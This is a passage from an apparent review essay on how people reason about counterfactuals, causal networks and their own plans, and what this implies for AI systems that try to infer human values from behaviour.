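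The last experiment tested whether some people follow Pearl while others ignore the actual case. In a chain of hormones A, B and C, each hormone usually matches the one before it, but participants were told of a mouse that had C without A or B. They then imagined observing that B was present. Any mix of the two rival models makes C at least as likely as A, but people judged A more likely, as the extended model predicts.

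| Model | Treatment of the actual case | Correlation with average judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's | Keeps every background cause | 0.21 |
| Unattached | Ignores the actual case | 0.66 |
| Minimal networks, by the psychologist Lance Rips | Breaks as few causal relationships as possible | 0.70 |
| Mixture | Blends Pearl's model with the unattached one | 0.83 |
| Extended structural | Keeps each background cause with probability 0.53 | 0.95 |

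The extended model has less of an advantage on data that its designers did not collect. For four earlier experiments by Rips about the parts of a machine, its correlation with the data was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for Rips's own model.

The wording of a counterfactual also affects how people interpret it. Lucas and Kemp cite work by Rips and Edwards in which people treated "if component B had not operated" as an observation and "if component B had failed" as an intervention. An AI system could therefore ask Ana seemingly the same question in two wordings and get two different answers, each correct for the question as she understood it.

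### Sampling instead of calculating

The extended model predicts people's answers but not how they reach them, and people presumably do not calculate probabilities over two copies of a network. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), propose that people take a small number of samples. In their counterfactual mutation sampler, a person starts from the actual case and moves from one complete state of the system to another, spending more time in likelier states. If she kept going forever, the share of time spent in each state would match the network's probabilities, wherever she started. If she stops early, her answer is biased towards what really happened. Their exogenous sampler works the same way but moves between states of the background causes. In both models, this bias results from limited effort, so no stability parameter is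 needed.

Forty-seven undergraduates were taught a causal structure in which hormone A causes B, and B and C can each cause D. Each cause sometimes fails to produce its effect, and B and D can also appear for other reasons. Each student answered 56 questions: 23 ordinary probability questions, 22 counterfactual questions about five particular mice, and 11 questions about how responsible one hormone was for the state of D.

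The extended structural model and the exogenous sampler each explained about 49% of the variation in a typical student's answers, and the mutation sampler explained about 41%. A baseline that ignores the actual mouse explained 36%, partly because many of the questions were not counterfactual. The extended model fit best for about 40% of students, the exogenous sampler for 29%, the baseline for 21% and the mutation sampler for 10%.

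The two leading models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with counterfactual judgements when Rehder and colleagues averaged the students together, but only 0.64 for the typical individual. An alignment method that has to learn what Ana thinks needs a high correlation for individuals. No model predicted the full range of judgements even on average. For example, when students imagined two of the mice without C, they thought D less likely than the models did. The models allow for B appearing in the imagined mouse and causing D, while the students seem to have assumed that B would stay absent, as it was in the actual mouse. Giving each variable its own stability might account for this, but it would also make the model harder to prove wrong.

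The median stability was 0.26, half the value that fitted Lucas and Kemp's data, although both studies asked about hormones in mice. The two values are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different answer scales and fitted the models differently. But individual students' values also ranged from near 0 to above 0.75, so an observer interpreting Ana's counterfactual answers would have to estimate Ana's stability rather than use a standard human value.

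### Judging a choice and learning from one

People also judge someone else's decision by imagining alternatives. In Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg's *That was close! A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about decisions*, a player chooses a red or a blue path, cannot switch, and has ten steps to reach a star. The paths look equally good at the start, but doors on them open and close at random.

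Fifty people watched each game and judged whether the player would have won on the other path. A model that reruns the game on that path, with the doors behaving as they actually did and a small chance that the player stalls, had a correlation of 0.94 with their average answers. Fifty others judged whether the player won or lost *because of* the chosen path. The first group's answers had a correlation of 0.96 with these judgments, compared with 0.21 for predictions that a third group made before seeing each game. A rule of thumb based on the result and the final positions of the doors reached 0.90 and had a slightly smaller average error. But it needed seven fitted numbers and could not distinguish a door that opened early from one that opened too late.

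When reasoning about counterfactuals, people in this experiment held much more firmly to the doors' actual behaviour than Lucas and Kemp's participants did to the actual state of an unrelated hormone. People in the door experiment could replay a video of the doors, which may have made it harder to imagine the doors behaving differently.

Learning values from these verdicts is risky. A player who lost because of the red path made no mistake, since the paths looked the same when she chose. If an AI system treated "she lost because she took the red path" as disapproval of the decision, it would learn to judge decisions by how they happened to turn out.

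In *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences* (2025), Yang and Gerstenberg found no clear evidence that imagining alternatives improves a person's judgement. Participants planned a route across a grid of 24 tiles, some of which usually turned into quicksand. They then watched an agent follow the route and saw which of its tiles were quicksand. Some participants then drew a better route for the same day, without finding out how it would have gone. The imagined routes contained fewer hazards than the actual ones, so people took the exercise seriously. But over 15 rounds they became no better at avoiding hazards than people who did not imagine alternatives. In a second study, with 98 people, those who imagined alternatives correctly classified 0.24 more tiles on average, with a plausible range from 1.01 fewer to 1.48 more.

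Yang and Gerstenberg suggest that the mental effort may have cancelled out any benefit, that the task may have been too simple, or that both groups imagined alternatives anyway. The result is consistent with the network assumption, because a perfect Bayesian reasoner has already drawn every conclusion from what she saw and would learn nothing by imagining another route. It is more of a problem for methods that rely on reflection to improve people's judgements, although one navigation task is weak evidence about reflection in general.

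### When a missing arrow does not block an inference

People also depart from causal networks in ordinary inference, and this affects the missing arrows that make the networks useful. Suppose that storms delay buses and bring down branches, and that branches have no effect on buses. Once Ana knows there is a storm, a fallen branch should tell her nothing more about the bus. This follows from the Markov condition, which says that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its own effects, direct or indirect, can tell us more about it. But people tend to think the bus is more likely to be late if a branch has fallen, even when they know there is a storm. Rehder (2016), in *Beyond Markov*, writes that people routinely violate the condition, and *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* reports that they do so however they learned about the network.

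The best evidence comes from people who had no causal story to add to. For *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures*, Derringer and Rottman (2018) recruited 230 people online to learn about invented microbes with three features. Participants had to work out from examples how the features were related, and could earn small bonuses for accuracy. The features' roles were random, so participants could not succeed by matching things that looked alike.

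In one set of 58 examples, the first and last of three features were connected only through the middle one. When the middle feature was present, the last had a probability of 0.83 if the first was present and 0.80 if it was absent. People's answers averaged 0.75 and 0.52. A general pull towards the middle of the scale cannot explain the larger gap between their answers, because it would have lowered both by about the same amount.

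A shortage of examples might explain part of the gap in people's answers. Only five of the 58 microbes had the middle feature without the first, and four of those had the last feature. A cautious learner who starts with one imaginary example each way would estimate the chance of the last feature at 5/7, or 0.71, for such microbes and 21/26, or 0.81, for those with both the first and middle features. That difference is less than half of the gap in people's answers.

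The size of the effect varies, and Derringer and Rottman list earlier experiments with gaps from roughly zero to 0.21. They also found a related error when an outcome has two possible causes. If a bus is late and Ana learns that there was an accident, she should become less confident that there was also a breakdown. In one of their sets, when the outcome was present, one cause had a probability of 0.82 if the other cause was absent and 0.47 if it was present. People's average answers were closer together, at 0.62 and 0.53. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, likewise note that people adjust less than the causal structure predicts.

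### A different network or too few samples

One reply is that people do obey the Markov condition, but in a different network from the one the experimenter has in mind. The thesis *Kausales Denken, Bayes-Netze und die Markov-Bedingung* traces apparent violations to what people know about the underlying causal processes. For example, Ana may think that half of all storms are severe. She thinks severe storms delay the bus 90% of the time and bring down branches 90% of the time, while mild storms delay the bus 50% of the time and bring down branches 10% of the time. If she knows there is a storm but not how severe it is, learning that a branch has fallen raises her probability of a late bus from 0.70 to 0.86, and learning that none has fallen lowers it to 0.54. Her reasoning is correct for a network that includes the storm's severity, which the experimenter left out.

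Another reply is that people have the right network but sample too little from it. Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, applies the original mutation sampler, which models ordinary inference. With no actual case to start from, a person begins sampling at a state that seems typical, such as one where everything is present or everything is absent. If she takes only a dozen or so samples, those states get too much weight. In Ana's samples, storms, late buses and fallen branches occur together too often, so a fallen branch seems informative about the bus even when she knows there is a storm.

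This account predicts that people will stop violating the Markov condition when no state is consistent with every causal link, because they then have no typical state to start from. Rehder taught people a structure in which one cause has two effects, and both effects influence a fourth variable. When every link made its effect more likely, people violated the condition in the usual way, treating one effect as evidence for the other even when they knew the state of the common cause. When he described one of the links into the fourth variable as preventive, no state was consistent with all four links, and the violations disappeared.

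A different network does not easily explain this. If people assumed a hidden variable behind the two effects, they should have kept assuming it when something further downstream changed. But each link came with a short explanation of how it worked, and a new explanation may have changed what else people assumed. Both replies could be right, for different people or different questions. They differ on the effect of thinking for longer, which should reduce the violations if people draw more samples but could increase them if people think of more hidden connections.

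Any fixed set of probabilities over a fixed list of variables fits some Bayesian network if we add enough arrows. Rehder and Davis, in *Testing a Process Model of Causal Reasoning With Inhibitory Causal Links*, call violations of the Markov condition incompatible with causal graphical models, but this is true only of the particular graph that an experimenter teaches. Adding storm severity to Ana's network is a tidy way to make such violations fit a network, and Lucas and Kemp's two linked copies do the same for imagined cases.

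Limited sampling is harder to represent within the network. The probabilities behind Ana's answers would change with how long she thought and where she started sampling, so a network fitted to her quick answers would mispredict her slow ones. To predict both, an observer needs a model of her network and of the procedure she runs on it. Nobody yet knows how much of the variation that Rehder and colleagues could not explain has this kind of cause and how much is noise.

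### What this does to evidence about values

Suppose Ana took the bus on a stormy morning, and an AI system asks how good the morning would have been if she had cycled. She hates rain, so a wet ride is worth −4 to her and a dry one +2. If she keeps the storm, as Pearl's procedure requires, she answers −4. With a stability of 0.53, she gives the storm a probability of only 0.67 in the imagined morning, and her answer is

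0.67 × (−4) + 0.33 × 2 ≈ −2

An AI system that assumed she followed Pearl's procedure would conclude that she minds a wet ride half as much as she does. Asking about more stormy mornings would make it more confident in the same mistake. If she also backtracks, reasoning that she would have cycled only after a clear forecast, her answer moves even closer to +2.

The AI could correct for this by also asking how likely a storm was in the morning she imagined. If she says 0.67, and gives a similar pair of answers about a calm morning, the AI can solve for the values of a wet ride and a dry one. This works only if she imagines the same thing when judging the probability and the value, and a change of wording might prevent that.

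Violations of independence create a different problem, because the right response depends on their cause. Suppose Ana sees a fallen branch during a storm and says she would rather walk than wait for the bus. She could say this because she takes the branch as a sign of a severe storm and so reasonably expects a long delay. In that case, an AI system that assumed the simpler network would underestimate the delay she expects and might conclude that she dislikes buses. She could also say the same thing because she stopped thinking too soon. She might then change her mind after a few more minutes, and a system that took her answer at face value would be acting on a mistake she would take back.

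## Human models written as programs or learned by neural networks

A probabilistic program can represent both what Ana believes and the procedure she uses to reach a quick or a slow answer from those beliefs. A neural network trained on people's past behaviour predicts a response directly from a description of the situation. Both can model kinds of thinking that a Bayesian network handles badly, but they can make it harder to say what a person values, or what it would mean to change one thing in her mind.

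### What a program can express

A Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) discusses someone who watches blips on a radar screen without knowing how many aircraft produced them. She can still ask whether two aircraft would have come dangerously close if there had been five more. No fixed list has exactly one position variable per aircraft for every possible number of aircraft. A program can draw the number of aircraft at random and then create a position variable for each one.

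A program can also call itself, which is known as recursion. To decide whether to cycle to work, Ana may need to predict how she will choose to travel home, and a program that models her can make this prediction by running its own decision procedure on the evening's choice. If the number of choices is fixed, we could write the same model as a large decision network with a separate copy of the procedure for each choice. But the program is much shorter, and by changing one line we can model an Ana who is mistaken about how she will choose later.

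### A planner that misjudges itself

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses such programs to infer the values of people who have false beliefs and change their minds over time. The paper models the changes of mind with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so a person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.2 now and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.4, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, she again has to choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, so she changes her mind and takes the $100.

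A naive planner does not predict this, because she assumes that her later self will weigh rewards as she does now. A sophisticated planner predicts her later choices correctly. The programs for the two planners are almost identical. In both, the function that chooses an action calls a function that calculates expected value, which calls the first function again to predict the next action. The naive version counts the delay from the present, while the sophisticated version resets it to zero for each later choice.

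In one of their examples, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, although an identical shop was slightly closer to where she started. If she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. An observer who assumes she is a noisy but otherwise ideal planner can explain her route only by assuming a lot of noise.

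To see how naive planning explains it, suppose the nearer doughnut shop is 3 steps away. The second is 4 steps away in a different direction, and the café is 2 steps past it. The café is worth 10 to Alice and a doughnut is worth 4, with k = 1 and delays measured in steps. At the start, the café's discounted value is 10/7 = 1.43 and the nearer doughnut's is 4/4 = 1.00, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the door of the second shop, the doughnut's discounted value is 4 and the café's is only 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in.

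Beth has the same tastes but is a sophisticated planner. She knows that the short route would end in a doughnut after 4 steps, which is worth 4/5 = 0.80 to her now. A longer, 8-step route avoids the shop and gets her to the café, which is worth 10/9 = 1.11. This also beats the nearer doughnut, so she takes the longer route.

If Alice is naive, her choices imply that the café is worth between 1.75 and 3 times as much to her as a doughnut. At a lower ratio she would have gone to the nearer shop, and at a higher one she would have resisted at the door. Beth's detour implies a ratio between 2.25 and 3, since above 3 she could have trusted herself on the short route.

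These ranges depend on k and on the type of planner, which a real observer does not know. Evans and colleagues therefore infer everything together:

P(values, beliefs, type, k, noise | actions) ∝ P(actions | values, beliefs, type, k, noise) × P(values, beliefs, type, k, noise)

Each route has more than one possible explanation. Alice may not have known that the nearer shop was open, and Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of the two routes in their own words, the three leading explanations for each route were the same as the program's. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. Another 120 people, who learned that the walker knew the restaurants and had chosen the café before, rated temptation highest.

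In another test, one person chooses doughnuts on two occasions and makes Beth's detour to the café on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. The match with the judges is weak evidence, because 27 out of 50 is nearly an even split and the share of people who hold an opinion differs from a degree of confidence. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human guesses about other people's tastes.

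Bayes' rule still applies to the richer model. The calculation was exact, apart from rounding continuous quantities to a grid, but only because the town was tiny. The richer model also makes behaviour more ambiguous, since tastes, beliefs and biases can all explain the same walk. If the planner is unrestricted, it cannot be distinguished from the values using behaviour alone.

### Planning over a simplified picture

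A person may also leave out part of the world when she plans. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in a bike lane because she hasn't noticed it. An observer who assumes she has noticed it might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

Their main example is another Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes she can get to the bakery only by going through an unlocked building, but she believes every building is locked. Suppose she goes to the bakery on the one day when it is on the open street, and to the fast-food restaurant on two days when the bakery is behind the building. Suppose also that each day she has a 0.95 probability of going to the best place she thinks she can reach, and a 0.05 probability of going to the other.

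| Prefers | Knows the building is unlocked | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |

An observer who assumes that she knows about the building compares only the first and third rows and becomes 95% sure that she prefers fast food. An observer who starts with equal probabilities for all four rows becomes about 90% sure that she prefers the bakery.

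Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. When the simulated walker overlooked shortcuts, standard inverse reinforcement learning was confidently wrong, while a model that jointly inferred her values and her picture of the maze was right. They also showed the routes to 100 people. In this hard case, 70% inferred the right preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier ones. The joint model's correlation with people's inferences was 0.97, against 0.76 for the standard method, but these figures are weak evidence because they come from only four scenarios.

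They also give an upper bound on how much worse a learner can do by ignoring the person's picture:

gap ≤ γ × R / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

Here γ is how much each later step counts relative to the one before, R is the largest possible reward, and the mismatch measures how far the simplified picture of what each action leads to is from the truth. The mismatch reaches its maximum of 2 when a person is certain of the wrong result, as with the unlocked building. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound is then 180. But total reward with these values always lies between −10 and 10, so no gap could exceed 20. The formula therefore can't be used to estimate how much reward is lost by overlooking a door, and the simulations are better evidence that the problem is real.

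The joint method still uses Bayes' rule, but the observer must know which simplifications to consider. The mazes involved two, and the researchers wrote both in by hand. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features that someone might overlook. If an AI system infers that Alice may have missed a door, it could tell her about it and see where she goes next.

### A new program for each question

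Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, suggest where people's simplified pictures come from. They propose that a person builds a small mental model for each question, using whatever background knowledge seems relevant, and then reasons coherently inside it. They call a system that works like this a Model Synthesis Architecture. In their version, a language model writes the small model as a probabilistic program:

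1. It translates the observations and questions into lines of code, using variables that the program does not define yet.
2. It writes down relevant background knowledge, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists what depends on what. It does this eight times, scores the results and keeps the best.
3. It writes a program that defines all the variables.
4. Ordinary software runs the program many times and discards every run that contradicts the observations. The remaining runs give the probability of each answer.

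For example, suppose someone mentions that Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match of a tug-of-war contest. One of the resulting programs gives every athlete a 5% chance of such an injury in each match and multiplies an injured athlete's strength by 0.7 afterwards. A standard model of tug-of-war has no variable for shoulders, so nobody could have entered this observation into it.

Wong and colleagues tested the system on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. People read the results of a few contests and judged how strong an athlete was, how hard she had tried (or, in biathlon, how well she had shot) and who would win next. In the first experiment, 78 people read explanations of how each sport worked. In the second, 80 people had to rely mostly on their general knowledge. In the third, 20 people also read comments that other participants had made up, such as one about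 an energy drink.

The programs' answers generally matched people's average answers about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. They matched better than the same language model's answers without a program, whether or not the model first reasoned in words. This advantage was largest in the third experiment and absent for biathlon. Without a program, the language model sometimes overreacted to surprises, for example by reversing its judgment of a fast runner after a single defeat.

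The language model was Llama 3.1 70B, which is much weaker than current systems. Wong and colleagues expect that leading reasoning models would do better on these questions but would also write better programs, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain. Their system could not handle an injury's effect on later matches until they showed it an example with events in order. Its answers also varied less than people's. AutoToM, another 2025 system, automatically builds models for inverse planning, the kind of inference Evans and colleagues did with hand-written planners.

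If people build a new model for each question, Ana has no single network for an observer to discover. If she is asked whether she will cycle tomorrow, she may think about the rain and say no. If she is then asked about the bus, she may think about the crowds and the fare and say no again. Each answer follows from a sensible small model, but an observer who treats both as evidence about one fixed set of variables has to explain the contradiction as noise.

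This is also a problem for the direct translator, which fills in the person's variables from the AI's knowledge. If her variables exist only once someone has asked a question, the translator must predict which model she would build, and that model may leave out the variable that matters most. Her background knowledge and her way of selecting from it are more stable than any one model, so an alignment method would presumably have to look for her concepts and values there. In Wong and colleagues' system, however, a language model supplies and selects the background knowledge, which makes the most important part of the person the hardest to interpret.

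### What it means to change a program

Pearl's kind of intervention sets one variable in a Bayesian network and cuts the arrows into it. *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis* (Witty, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) treats an intervention as an edit to a program's code, which can also represent less drastic changes. The paper's example is about whether a student's belief in her own ability helps her succeed, given that skill affects both belief and success. Replacing the line of code for belief with a constant represents an imaginary pill that holds her confidence at a set level, and this is Pearl's kind of intervention. Encouragement adds 3 to her average belief but leaves it dependent on her skill. A test beforehand raises her skill by 2 and makes her belief about it much more accurate.

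Witty and colleagues use as their prior a program that generates candidate programs, half of which include an effect of belief on success. They simulated data for ten students in each condition using a program that includes this effect. The inferred probability of an effect was low with ordinary observations alone and rose as they added the experiments. The inference was approximate, and they expect larger problems to need more powerful techniques.

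Such edits suit human minds because most influences on people are more like encouragement than like the pill. A newspaper article about floods might make Ana more worried about storms in general while she still responds to the forecast. We could represent this in a Bayesian network by changing a probability table, but a program lets us combine many edits like this and add new variables.

This freedom means that fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway can change a program's outcome, which cannot happen in a structural causal model. Ibeling and Icard (2018) give an example in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*. If Alf were in trouble, his neighbours Bea and Cam would each want to help, but neither wants to go if the other is already going. Each looks out, sees nobody and sets off, so both go. But if we hold "Bea is going" at "true" from the beginning of the run,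 Cam sees her and stays at home. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) finds the same failure in programs with random steps.

The same thing could happen inside Ana's head. Suppose she checks the forecast, decides to take the bus, and warns a colleague about the storm. If we fix "Ana takes the bus" from the moment she wakes up, she may never check the forecast or warn her colleague. If we fix it after she has checked, she still gives the warning. So "if Ana had taken the bus" is ambiguous in the program unless we specify when the change takes effect.

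We could use a separate variable for each moment, but then we would need to know the order of events inside the program. Ibeling and Icard (2019) identify a class of programs that avoid the problem. In these programs, each variable is written at most once, influence runs only forwards in time, and fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. They prove that such programs are equivalent to a class of structural equations with infinitely many variables. There may still be no general procedure to determine whether one variable in a program influences another.

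Counterfactuals are harder still, and Witty and colleagues leave open whether code edits can handle them. According to *MultiVerse* (2019), answering counterfactual questions in existing programming languages required clumsy workarounds, such as changing the model or building several models. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) describes a method that copies the program, enters what happened into one copy and makes the imagined change in the other. The two copies resemble Lucas and Kemp's two linked networks.

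But a program may create some variables in only one of the two runs. If Ana took the bus on Thursday, the program may never have sampled whether her bike would have had a puncture. Pearl's procedure keeps the background causes as they were, so it doesn't specify how to treat a chance event that never took place. The designer has to decide, for instance by sampling the event afresh.

### Neural networks trained to predict people

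Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is a neural network derived from a language model and trained on Psych-101, a large collection of results from psychology experiments. It does not use a hand-written theory of the mind. Its creators want a single model that can predict human behaviour in any domain, and they see this as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

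Centaur's critics accept that it predicts well but object to calling it a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models only behaviour, because it proposes no mechanism for human thought and could in principle fit data that did not come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs shows human-likeness only if outputs are all that matters, an assumption Centaur's proponents do not defend. The paper also dismisses the resemblance between artificial neural networks and the brain as superficial.

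We can ignore these objections if an alignment method only needs to predict Ana's answers to questions like those in the training data. They matter more when it must predict her answers about unfamiliar situations. There are no recorded answers to check those predictions against, so the only reason to trust them is that the model reaches answers the way she would.

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict individuals' views. Their main comparison does not include Centaur. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning. The models had to predict a person's current views from the interview, and also how those views would shift under a new condition, such as the authorities deleting camera footage after two days. A predicted shift counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point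 scale.

The best systems correctly predicted 78% of participants' current views and 69% of their shifted views, compared with 66% and 58% for always giving the most common answer. When 13 participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 85% and 86% of the time. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Li and colleagues also varied the information that they gave to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model:

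| Information about the person | Current views | Shifted views |
|---|---|---|
| Her interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Her interview on a different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Demographic details only | 58.5% | 39.8% |

A person's views on healthcare made almost no difference to how well GPT-4o predicted her current views on zoning, though they should have helped if the model had picked up how she thinks. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic and do not capture a consistent way of reasoning. However, people may reason differently about different topics, and the comparison cannot rule this out. The models also tended to miss changes of mind. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether a view had changed only 49% of the time, but about the direction of change 89% of the time.

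### Where the values would be

Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still fail to identify what this person values. A program like theirs has a separate variable for values, which an observer can read after inference. A neural network trained only to predict behaviour is not built with such a variable. It may have learned an equivalent, but accurate predictions do not show whether the equivalent exists or where it is in the network.

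An observer could use the neural network in place of Ana, collect thousands of simulated choices and apply inverse decision-making to them. The observer could also show the network the same morning with two different forecasts, or restart it before each of Armstrong's brief questions. But even with more choices, the observer would still need assumptions about how Ana plans. Asking the network directly what Ana values would be quicker, but it would predict what she would say, just as the human simulator predicts what a person would say about the diamond.

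The observer can still use Bayes' rule if the description includes the candidate values. The observer could tell a language model that Ana hates rain, record how often the simulated Ana takes the bus, and then repeat this for an Ana who tolerates rain. These frequencies replace the logistic rule's 0.86 and 0.20. But they would reflect how the training data portray people who hate rain, which may not match how Ana's own dislike of rain affects her choices.

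It is just as unclear where to make an imagined change. Ibeling and Icard (2018) treat neural networks as programs that we can intervene on by controlling the input. They note that a request for a picture of a city might produce blue sky and clouds, while a request for a city with a blue sky might produce no clouds. Similarly, if we tell a simulated Ana that Thursday's forecast was clear, the network may respond as if the weather was probably calm. In her Bayesian network, the probability of a storm depends on whether someone observes the clear forecast, fakes it or imagines it for a stormy day. A prompt for any of these three cases could begin with the same sentence, so the observer would have to specify which one is meant, and the network might still not respond to the difference as Ana would.

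Ravfogel and colleagues' method can hold a language model's random choices fixed while someone edits the model. Those choices determine which words the model produces, but they need not correspond to anything in Ana's life, such as the flat tyre that kept her off her bike on Thursday.

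## People without one consistent set of beliefs and goals

A program can make Ana impatient, forgetful or wrong about her future self, but the programmer still gives her one set of values for an observer to find. Real people may have several conflicting sets of values, or motives that nobody can separate from their beliefs. If Ana were like this, a better model of her might not help an observer find her values, because she would have no single set to find.

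### Three votes in one head

*Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) describes a simple agent without one consistent set of goals. The agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, and it has three separate preference orderings over the outcomes. If one action beats the others on at least two of the orderings, the agent always takes it. Otherwise it picks at random.

Suppose Ana works like this, with one part that cares about money, one about company and one about speed:

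| Part | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Money | Bike, ordinary bus, tourist bus, taxi |
| Company | Ordinary bus, tourist bus, taxi, bike |
| Speed | Taxi, bike, ordinary bus, tourist bus |

She chooses the bike over the ordinary bus because the bike is cheaper and faster, and the bus is better only for company. She chooses the ordinary bus over a taxi, and a taxi over the bike. No set of values can produce these choices, since the bike would have to be worth more than the bus, the bus more than the taxi, and the taxi more than the bike.

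An observer could still fit the logistic rule to a long record of such choices. The best fit gives all three options the same value and predicts each choice with probability 0.5. The observer would conclude that Ana doesn't care how she travels, although each of her choices was certain.

The minimum requirement orthonormal suggests is that a learner should not bring about Y when it could bring about X, if all three orderings rank X above Y. The tourist bus is more expensive, emptier and slower than the ordinary bus, so an AI system should never book Ana onto it when the ordinary bus is available. This requirement is weak because it lets the AI choose freely between the bike, the ordinary bus and the taxi.

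Even so, a learner that copies Ana can fail it. When all four options are available, none wins and Ana picks at random, so she takes the tourist bus a quarter of the time. Offering her only the two buses helps, because she then always takes the ordinary one. But she would do the same if only two of her parts preferred it, so her choice does not show whether the parts are unanimous.

The requirement also becomes weaker as the number of parts grows. Three unrelated orderings agree on a quarter of all pairs of outcomes, and ten agree on only 1 pair in 512. A person's parts are presumably not unrelated, and all of them probably prefer that she avoid a horrible death. An AI that respected only unanimous preferences might therefore avoid catastrophes but give little help with everyday choices, such as how she commutes.

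Human brains are harder still, according to orthonormal. They probably contain rules of thumb for judging how good an outcome is, but an observer cannot assume that people act on the best-rated option, or that the rules use all the important information. The observer doesn't even know whether the rules rate situations or actions. Still, orthonormal has some hope because evaluation may be a roughly separate step between seeing and acting, and because selection has made these steps work at least fairly well.

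### Parts that mix beliefs with motives

The toy Ana keeps her beliefs separate from her preferences, but Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* describes a mind without even that separation. Kulveit starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain uses layers of models to predict what its senses will report and corrects the models when the predictions are wrong. Under active inference, the brain can also remove an error by acting to make the prediction come true.

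In a decision network, the probability that Ana arrives dry and the value she puts on arriving dry are two separate numbers. In Kulveit's picture, part of her predicts that she will be dry, and the mismatch between that prediction and the rain on her face drives her to find shelter. The prediction serves as both a belief and a goal. In the same way, a person who firmly expects to fail may act in ways that lead to failure, because failure would confirm the prediction. An observer who models this person with a decision network would have to explain the behavior as a desire to fail or as a mistake.

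Kulveit suggests that evolution inserted goal-directed parts into this machinery. Each part pursues an abstract variable, such as hunger or social status, and treats the other parts as possible competitors. The person's behaviour results from this competition and need not maximise anything.

A commenter on the post agreed that inferring values from people is hard but objected to the post's argument for this conclusion. At least one version of active inference can reproduce expected-utility planning exactly, so the theory does not necessarily predict any behaviour beyond what a decision network can. The commenter also looked for evidence for active inference and found none that seemed convincing. People are often curious, whereas an agent that only wanted accurate predictions would eventually try to remove everything new from its surroundings.

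The commenter also pointed out that beliefs and values are hard to separate even in standard decision theory. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version, a person ranks possible pieces of news. Suppose Ana thinks wet and dry mornings are equally likely and values them at −1 and +1. If we change the probabilities to 0.25 and 0.75 and the values to −2 and +2/3, each probability multiplied by its value stays the same, and so does her ranking of the news. The same method works with more kinds of morning. Kulveit replied that this problem is more limited, because the change leaves the structure of her decisions intact.

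In the same exchange, Kulveit gave a credence of 0.95 to predictive processing as a theory of perception, 0.8 to the hypothesis of competing parts, and only 0.6 to active inference as a basic design principle of the mind. Two claims together can't be likelier than either one alone, so the 0.8 can't include active inference and is best read as confidence in the parts. Psychotherapy and cases where people seem to work against themselves also provide some support for the parts.

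The commenter thought it would be good news if the mind were a collection of agents that each have a utility function, because an AI could look for a fair division between them. This would give an answer for the voting Ana when her choices are circular. But the AI would first have to identify the parts and put their values on a common scale. Setting the scale is already a problem with a single set of values, and the observer has even less evidence about a part that never acts alone.

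### Opposite values, identical behaviour

Even a person with one perfectly consistent set of values can defeat an observer who doesn't know how she plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function R, which represents her values, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. To make things as easy as possible, they let the observer know exactly what she would do in every situation. The observer only has to find a pair for which

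p(R) = her behaviour

Any values at all will do. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces Ana's actual behaviour. This proof is trivial, but other solutions look more like a mind. For every planner p there is an opposite planner −p, which does with any values what p would do with their negatives. So

−p(−R) = p(R)

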